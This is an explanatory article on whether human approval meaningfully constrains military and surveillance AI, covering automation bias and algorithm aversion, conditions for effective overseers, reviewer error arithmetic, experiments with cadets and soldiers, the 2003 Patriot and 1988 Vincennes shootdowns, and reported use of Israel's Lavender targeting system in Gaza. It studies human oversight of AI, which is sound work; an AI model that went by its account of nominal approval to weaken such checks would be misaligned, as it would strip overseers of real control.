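# Human oversight of military and surveillance AI: whether it works and who should hold it

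## What human approval is and how to tell whether it constrains a machine

Human oversight of military and surveillance AI means that people can and do check, correct or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Armed forces use AI systems to pick out people and buildings for attack. Police, immigration and intelligence agencies use them to match faces and sift communications. Agencies commonly say that a person approves what the machine recommends, but this doesn't show whether the approval changes anything. The person may study each case and refuse some, or may sign whatever appears on the screen. The second is nominal approval, a required human sign-off that in practice leaves the machine's recommendation unchanged.

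### The systems and the people who watch them

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets, matches or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. In targeting, it may filter intelligence, forecast enemy movements or nominate targets, according to Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines.

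If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something prevents it, but if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person still has to believe the output and act on it before it causes harm.

A person *in the loop* must approve each action, while a person *on the loop* watches and can intervene. The American Patriot air-defence missile can work either way. In manual mode, the system detects and selects an incoming object but engages it only if the operator decides to. In auto-fire mode, the system engages by itself, and an operator who watches the screen, ready to stop it, is on the loop. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from the Patriot that the line between the two kinds of system depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command as much as on the hardware. If an operator passively approves every recommendation, a decision-support system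 becomes, in practice, an autonomous weapon.

Human approval takes time, and sometimes the delay matters. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper for the think tank cep, gives the example of a car's emergency brake, which could lead to a pile-up if it waited for the driver's approval. A brake that acts alone can also stop the car in error before the driver can prevent it. Missile defence has the same problem, but there is usually time for a person to review a list of people to bomb next week.

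Oversight also happens in four layers, and they see different things.

- **The operator** sees one case at a time and can stop that case.
- **The commander**, or in a civilian agency the manager, authorises the operation. The commander also decides how many people review the machine's output, how quickly, and how confident the machine must be before a name reaches them.
- **Reviewers inside the agency**, such as lawyers and weapons testers, examine the system as a whole, often before it enters service. International law requires one such check: Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. It is less clear whether the duty covers decision-support software.
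- **Outside bodies**, such as courts and legislatures, can forbid a use, cut its funding or demand records.

No layer of oversight can fully replace another. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one faulty report, while a system designer watches for a slow loss of accuracy over many. Like the radiologist, an operator who sees forty faces in a shift judges single cases, and forty will probably be too few to show that the software is wrong more often about one ethnic group.

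### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives civilian examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

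The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe both errors and attribute algorithm aversion to too little trust in the system or too much confidence in oneself. Correcting one error can easily cause the other. An officer who is told that the system is unreliable may start rejecting good recommendations along with bad ones.

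*Meaningful human control* is a standard that requires human involvement to be more than a formality, but states and scholars define it differently. Küsters and Conradie use a philosophical version with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons. The tracing condition requires an identifiable person to understand the system well enough to be morally responsible for using it. In the legal debate, Blanchard and Bruun report a widely held view that people must be able to foresee and control a weapon's behaviour and effects to a reasonable degree.

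A weapon can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A commander might predict exactly which vehicles a weapon will hit, but the weapon would still fail the tracking condition if it could not respond to a driver who surrenders. Neither test gives an inspector much to look for in a control room.

### Five conditions

It is easier to check whether the overseer has what the job requires: information, time, competence, authority to refuse, and independence from people who want approval. This list overlaps with that of Sterz and colleagues, who require causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

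A reviewer needs information to judge whether a machine's recommendation is right, and the machine's own explanation is a poor substitute for evidence. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine-learning system. When the system was wrong and gave a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians made significantly worse choices. A targeting officer therefore needs to see the footage, intercepted call or location record behind a recommendation, not just a sentence summarising it.

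A reviewer needs time to use that material. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, even with sample solutions and no lives at stake.

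Competence means understanding both the subject and how the machine can fail. In the Basque Country, police and judges have used a scoring tool to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner, reportedly often without enough training to interpret the score, and some followed it uncritically. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an older difficulty in 1983. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

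Overseers must have the authority to refuse in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no difference "pseudo-options". *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than overseers with one. If that holds outside the experiment, requiring approval from people who cannot refuse also weakens the sense of responsibility that approval is supposed to create.

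Independence matters because a reviewer who meets the other four conditions may still approve decisions under pressure. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax and welfare records and sent people demands for repayment. Staff could in theory override the system, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. Pressure can also be less explicit. In an experiment by the European Commission's research service, which tested AI advice on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implied. When an overseer serves the interests of those it is meant to check, this is called *capture*.

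Independence does not make up for a lack of authority, however. When the UK exams regulator graded pupils by algorithm in 2020, it set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### A worked example

Suppose a system marks 1,000 targets and a share *e* = 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer looks at each one, catches a share *d* of the wrong targets, and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the right ones. Gaube and colleagues treat this kind of monitoring as a signal detection task, in which *d* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

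The wrong targets that get through make up e(1 − d) of the original list, and the right ones (1 − e)(1 − f). The error share among approved targets is therefore:

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If *f* is 5%, a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors approves 80 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so about 8.6% of the approved targets are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% approves 20 wrong targets and the same 855 right ones, which lowers the share to about 2.3%. All these figures are invented for illustration. The table also includes a reviewer who refuses 5% of the list at random.

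| Reviewer | Approved | Wrong among approved | Error share | Refusals that were corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | none |
| Refuses 5% at random | 950 | 95 | 10% | 5 of 50 |
| d = 20%, f = 5% | 935 | 80 | 8.6% | 20 of 65 |
| d = 80%, f = 5% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% | 80 of 125 |

Review lowers the error share only when *d* is larger than *f*, which means the reviewer can tell wrong targets from right ones better than chance. The random reviewer refuses 50 targets without lowering the error share.

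Requiring a second signature reduces errors only modestly. If two people each catch 20% of errors and judge independently, a wrong target passes both of them 64% of the time, and the error share falls from 8.6% to about 7.3%. The reduction is smaller if the second person tends to trust the first.

As machines become more accurate, a larger share of a reviewer's refusals are mistakes. If only 1% of the 1,000 targets are wrong, the good reviewer refuses 8 wrong targets and about 50 correct ones, so most of the refusals are mistakes. Colleagues and superiors will notice, and the reviewer may well learn to stop refusing.

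The time available for each review also matters. One person working without a break would need about 5.6 hours to review 1,000 targets at 20 seconds each, roughly what officers reportedly spent on machine-marked targets in Gaza, and 50 hours at three minutes each. Nobody can choose *d* directly, but a commander who sets the number of reviewers and the daily number of targets largely determines it.

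### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

The random reviewer in the table approves 95% of targets, and the weak but real one approves 93.5%. An outsider could not tell from these percentages alone which reviewer was doing any good. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of targets if the machine were wrong 1% of the time.

Most of the argument about what approval rates mean comes from the courts, where judges also rule on requests from people who want approval. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 police applications for search warrants in Utah. Judges eventually approved 98% of them, and over 93% at the first attempt. These rates don't necessarily mean that judges rubber-stamp applications. According to a review in Jotwell, which publishes short assessments of legal scholarship, the researchers concede that nobody knows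 what the right approval rate would be, and that police officers probably learn what judges require and adjust their requests.

The timestamps are stronger evidence of cursory review. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened and approved one application in ten within 60 seconds. After allowing for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had not read many of the approved warrants carefully, or had not read them in full. In a random subsample, they also found cases in which review had clearly failed.

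Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* is the best-known defence of a high approval rate. The secret court, which authorises US intelligence surveillance, had by then approved 99.97% of requests. Applications take time and put reputations at risk. The government's lawyers appear before the same court year after year and can predict its decisions, so they have little reason to submit a request they expect to lose. The court also tells them its provisional view before they file a final version. Its presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that the published statistics count only final applications (Walton, *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*). Over three months that year, 24.4% of matters underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. A former chief judge again rejected the "rubber stamp" label in 2026 (MLex,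 2026).

Clarke points out that judges approve 99.93% of ordinary criminal wiretaps, almost the same rate as the court's. This could be because agencies hold back weak requests, but it fits equally well with judges deferring whenever they hear only one side, an objection Clarke accepts as credible. The argument therefore shows only that the approval rate is not evidence against the court.

It also applies poorly to machines. A lawyer who files a hopeless application wastes time and risks embarrassment. A refusal has no such consequences for software, which can produce another recommendation at once. Weak recommendations will keep reaching the reviewer unless somebody responds to refusals by making the system more selective. If nobody does, a very high approval rate is more suspicious for a targeting system than for a court, but it still doesn't prove that the review is inadequate, because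 the system might be accurate.

### Counting corrections

The useful measure is how often the outcome differs from what the machine alone would have produced, and whether the differences are corrections. The count should include recommendations that somebody withdrew or altered because they expected a reviewer to object. Otherwise it misses the effect Clarke describes.

The number of times people overrule a machine cannot serve as a score for good oversight, because more overrides can accompany worse results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on automated hiring, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers could depart from the recommendations of a job test. Where managers appeared to make more exceptions, the people they hired did worse on average. This is a correlation from one kind of hiring, and it does not show that managers should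 never overrule a test.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) already lists several suitable measures, including error detection rates, override frequency, and regular tests that plant anomalies among real cases. Planted errors give an estimate of *d*, and planted cases known to be correct would give one of *f*. The EDPS also suggests occasionally testing operators without the machine, which indicates what they would have decided alone. It adds that a system that needs frequent correction should not be in service until its makers have dealt with the faults.

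Reviewers who suspect they are being tested may pay unusual attention, and planted errors are useful only if they resemble the machine's real errors. Checking decisions about real targets is harder because somebody has to establish the truth afterwards. If an officer refuses a target, there may be no strike or investigation to show whether the refusal was right, and nobody will discover a mistaken approval unless someone checks who was killed.

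## Experiments and accidents in which people checked a machine's target advice

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can measure how often people catch the errors. Armed forces rarely have that figure for real targets. Accident investigators start from one decision known to be wrong and reconstruct what the crew could see, how long they had, and what they had been trained to expect.

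### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who become army officers when they graduate. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task earlier, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They could tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, participants went through ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features partly or fully hidden. They then received a recommendation from an adviser and could keep or change their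 answer.

The experiment had nine conditions. Eight varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The human analyst served as a comparison, because people also follow bad advice from colleagues.

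Cadets changed 14% of their answers after receiving advice, and members of the public changed 23%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets, but they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing. The adviser's testing status made little difference to the public group.

To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the features against a guide.

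| What participants did | Share of which trials | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | All easier trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | All easier trials with AI advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (regression estimate) | Easier trials with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

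The 3.9% and the 8.3% describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9% is the number of times people followed wrong advice divided by all the trials, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3% comes from a regression that uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. The advice was wrong in roughly half the trials, so counting only those roughly doubles the percentage (20 errors in about 258 trials is 8%). The 8.3% is the better guide to an overseer's performance because it measures how often people follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

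The 45% is weak evidence that either group distrusted the AI. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But if the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 refusals would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. The count more likely includes cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI, and kept their answer. According to the article, the count covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

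A similar problem probably makes the error rates too low. A participant who misidentified an aircraft and then got the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch. If people were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in about 199 of the cadets' trials and 414 of the public's. Cadets would then have abandoned a correct answer about 10% of the time and the public about 35%. These estimates are rough, but the cadets' advantage is at least as large as in the published figures.

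The source of that advantage is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives the idea little support, because AI background, trust in AI and practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Only being at West Point did, and this could reflect general military training, the academy's selection of students, or more effort. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and a person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice.

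The experiment has other limits. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course who earned a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. They faced no danger and had no commander waiting for an answer. The cadets' 3.9% figure is based on only 20 errors. The experiment could detect errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which someone misses a threat because the machine gave no alert. The public took the survey in 2022, whereas the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but attitudes to an AI adviser may have changed in three years.

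### Knowing a little about AI

The public group came from a larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

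The results roughly followed that curve. Participants with the least AI background had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Self-confidence mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

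These figures measure switching, which is not always a mistake. Because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, people who switched more often also corrected more errors. A separate analysis suggests that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the advice. Their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

If the curve is right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers worse at checking an AI system's advice, by teaching them enough to trust the system but not enough to recognise its failures. But the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through a course. The rise from 20% to 25% is also small.

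### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone campaign, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

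The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but it agreed or disagreed with them regardless of whether they were right. In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 adults online did so in 67.3%. They had seen pictures of children and of the destruction from a drone strike beforehand, and they reported taking the task seriously.

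When the robot disagreed, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. When the robot agreed with their first answer, participants became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement contained no information. An officer who reports high confidence after the machine agrees may therefore have no better grounds for it than before.

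The 58% and 67% are not directly comparable with the published West Point rates, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed. The rough estimates of 10% for cadets and 35% for the public are closer to the same measure, and they are still much lower. One likely reason is that people in the drone task had nothing to check once the symbol disappeared, and they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the wings and tail with a guide.

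Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, and those who kept their initial identification despite the machine's disagreement had been more confident in it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the recommendation, or showing it only on request. Neither experiment included soldiers, and the researchers designed the memory task to create uncertainty, not to copy military targeting.

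### Experiments with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports a much larger and more realistic experiment that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion.

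*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky writes that scholars often assume, without evidence, that officers will defer to AI, but he also warns against relying heavily on a single study.

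This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a targeting machine. But it measures how willing people are to approve strikes, and a person can approve fewer strikes without choosing them any better, like the random reviewer described earlier. For the same reason, an explanation that raises approval of AI recommendations is an improvement only if it doesn't raise approval of the bad ones equally.

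*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched short films of a person approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a remote weapon and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software. Some of the labels were wrong, and the trainees largely ignored the labels overall.

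Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. The trainees had room to improve, since in one set of films they were much less likely to decide correctly when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes, and note that the instructions had warned them about faulty labels. Each trainee saw only 12 films, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

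People may respond differently to advice on moral questions, because they have nothing on the screen to check it against. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 moved towards that option. The proportion was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

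No group answered the question three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering. Still, the cadets' answers were at least as unstable as they were deferential. If an officer's view depends on which recommendation came last, whoever decides the order of the briefing has considerable influence over the approval.

Most evidence about senior officers concerns what they say. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems with different combinations of features. The officers reported more trust in systems that had non-lethal purposes, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. This contradicts the idea that senior officers accept any machine uncritically, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an actual recommendation.

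Across these experiments, people seem to defer most when they have no evidence of their own. Students who had lost sight of a symbol followed a robot whose advice was effectively random, while trainees watching a film ignored the labels on it. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Three air-defence shootdowns, one in 1988 and two in 2003, test it under worse conditions, with crews who believed an attack was imminent.

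### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made that error more likely to be fatal.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March 2003. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification request and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

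Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types found around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

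The board considered the crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. They had therefore learned to do the task quickly without learning enough about how the machine could fail.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the launchers were on standby, but the system was in auto-fire mode. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and did not know that this would make them fire. They fired without anybody giving an order to engage.

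The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft, even rare errors make up a substantial share of the alarms. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a rate invented for illustration, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and almost a third of its missile alarms would be friendly aircraft.

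An operator who knew this would have a reason to hesitate. But according to the board, the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

The crews had limited information and very little time, and a real missile could have killed them if they waited. They were also doing roughly what the army had taught them to do, so blaming them for automation bias would be too simple.

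### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, displays and weapons control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the case as algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

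The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the weaker claim that Aegis had correct data pointing to a civilian aircraft but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The recorded data showed a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. Crew members nevertheless reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and some told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

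The investigators thought the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport flight 655 had just left. Both civilian and military aircraft used the airport, and intelligence had warned the crew about F-14s there. An operator had apparently left his equipment pointed at the airport instead of moving it to follow the airliner. The report of a descent had no such explanation, and the investigators concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led people to distort the data without realising it.

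The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was already exchanging fire with Iranian boats. He ordered radio warnings to the aircraft but got no answer. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was also tracking the aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The crew misread or misremembered figures that the system was displaying correctly. This differs from the mistake that Kahn and colleagues tried to measure with their aircraft task, in which a person receives a correct recommendation and overrules it. More trust in machines would not necessarily have helped the crew, since the men who reported a descending fighter presumably thought they were reporting what the machine showed.

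The displays made this kind of error easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a small display and compare successive readings during a battle to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigation led to recommendations to show altitude on the large screens, examine ways of marking an aircraft as ascending or descending, and research the effects of stress. The Navy later funded a long programme on tactical decision-making under stress.

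An officer might therefore have the right evidence available and still be unable to use it. For modern decision-support systems, whether a tired officer will see the contradictory evidence in the time available is a more useful question than whether the reviewer has access to the underlying footage or location record, which suppliers can truthfully say is the case.

### Which of the five conditions training can supply

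Training can make operators competent if it covers the machine's errors as well as its normal operation. The West Point cadets paid attention to how well an adviser had been tested, and they were better than the public at keeping a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. The Patriot crews were also trained, but their training encouraged them to trust the software. A better course would include false alarms at a realistic rate, so that operators learned how often to expect them and what they looked like.

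Training people to function under fear is harder. None of these experiments put participants in danger, and people who do well in a classroom may do worse in battle. Simulations that include noise, competing tasks and misleading reports from colleagues would be a better test than aircraft silhouettes.

Practice can make routine checks faster, but it could not have given the Tornado crew ten minutes instead of one. In bombing campaigns, the time available depends mostly on the number of targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a traditional process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system produces 50 in a day. With the same number of reviewers, the time available for each target would fall by a factor of about 180, which is more than training could make up for.

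The information an officer receives depends on the equipment and on the people who configure it. Training can teach officers to ask for the original footage, but they can't examine an alternative that the software has already removed. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap". The system filters out the competing possibilities and presents a single best target, so the commander never learns that there was a choice. The aircraft experiments could not detect this problem because they presented a single aircraft and both possible answers.

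Officers can learn in training that they have the authority to refuse, but training can't give them that authority or protect them if they use it. We can learn very little from the experiments about how authority and protection affect refusals, because participants could reject any recommendation without consequences. The accidents don't help much either. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, and Rogers could have held his fire, but they had bad information and little time to decide.

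The experiments also don't test whether reviewers can stay independent of people who want targets approved, because a cadet taking a survey has no commander with a quota of targets and nobody's career depends on the answer. Kahn and colleagues accept that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior officers would be responsible for the errors. They interpret the use of the Israeli system Lavender this way. They doubt early reports that officers had only seconds to review each target, and point instead to the level of confidence that commanders had accepted.

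## Lavender: officers approving machine-marked targets in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, officers approved air strikes on people with high scores. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) points out that most public information about this comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The Israeli military disputes much of it.

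The fullest account appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender, which marked people, and "Where's Daddy?", which tracked marked people and alerted an officer when one of them came home. The same publications had earlier investigated the Gospel, which marked buildings that the army believed militants were using.

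The military said publicly that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day.

### From a score to a strike

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones passed to relatives or strangers. For example, Lavender could mark a man who has nothing to do with Hamas because he uses a phone that his brother, a Hamas fighter, gave him.

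In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After Hamas killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever his rank. There were now tens of thousands of possible targets, far too many for the old procedure.

Engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants to find people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of suspicious features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones every few months. A man whose phone has a militant's history could therefore get a high score. If the score is above that day's threshold, an officer checks that the target is male, perhaps by listening to his voice, and approves him.

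Someone then adds the target's name to "Where's Daddy?", a system that sends an alert when he enters his home. Other software estimates how many civilians are in the house by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that has left. If half the neighbours have fled, a house of ten counts as five. If the estimate is within the permitted limit, the air force can bomb the house once the man is home. One officer described a case in which the alert came at 8 p.m. and the strike at 3 a.m. The target had moved elsewhere by then, but two other families with children were in the building.

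In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked who had been killed after each strike. The officers said the army dropped this check for junior targets, so nobody would learn if the man killed was a civilian carrying his brother's phone.

People made decisions at every stage, but they made most of them for thousands of names at once.

| Decision | What it applied to | Who described it |
| --- | --- | --- |
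| Allow strikes on junior militants at home | Every member of the armed wing | Several officers |
| Choose whose data to train Lavender on | Every resident it scored | One source who worked with the data scientists |
| Set the score that makes someone a target | Every resident; it changed repeatedly | B., and a colonel in a 2023 lecture |
| Check that the target is male | One name | Several officers; only B. gave 20 seconds |
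| Add names to the tracking system | Batches of names | Several officers; one added about 1,200 on his own initiative |
| Limit the number of civilians a strike may kill | All junior targets; it changed repeatedly | One source said 20, another 15 |
| Use unguided bombs | All junior targets | Three officers |
| Check again that the target is home | One strike, and officers often skipped it | Three officers had seen a strike on a house the target was not in |

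### The 20 seconds and the 37,000 names

The 20-second figure comes from B. alone. He said he handled dozens of names a day this way and added "zero added value as a human". Others confirmed that checking that the target was male was the only step required before bombing a junior suspect's home, so B.'s account of the procedure is better supported than his estimate of the time.

B. probably spent so little time on each name because the procedure required him only to check whether the target was male, which is quick. The number of names doesn't explain it, even allowing for his other duties, because 50 names at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes.

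Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. called this a peak and said the number depended on where the army set the threshold. The 37,000 figure is not the number of people the army attacked. According to Gaza's health ministry, Israeli forces killed about 15,000 Palestinians in the first six weeks of the war, including people who were never on any list, so most of those marked could not have been killed in that period.

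The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants went on. One officer, E., said it lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks later, around the time of the ground invasion, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The officers said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, so if E. is right, the army had almost stopped bombing junior suspects by then.

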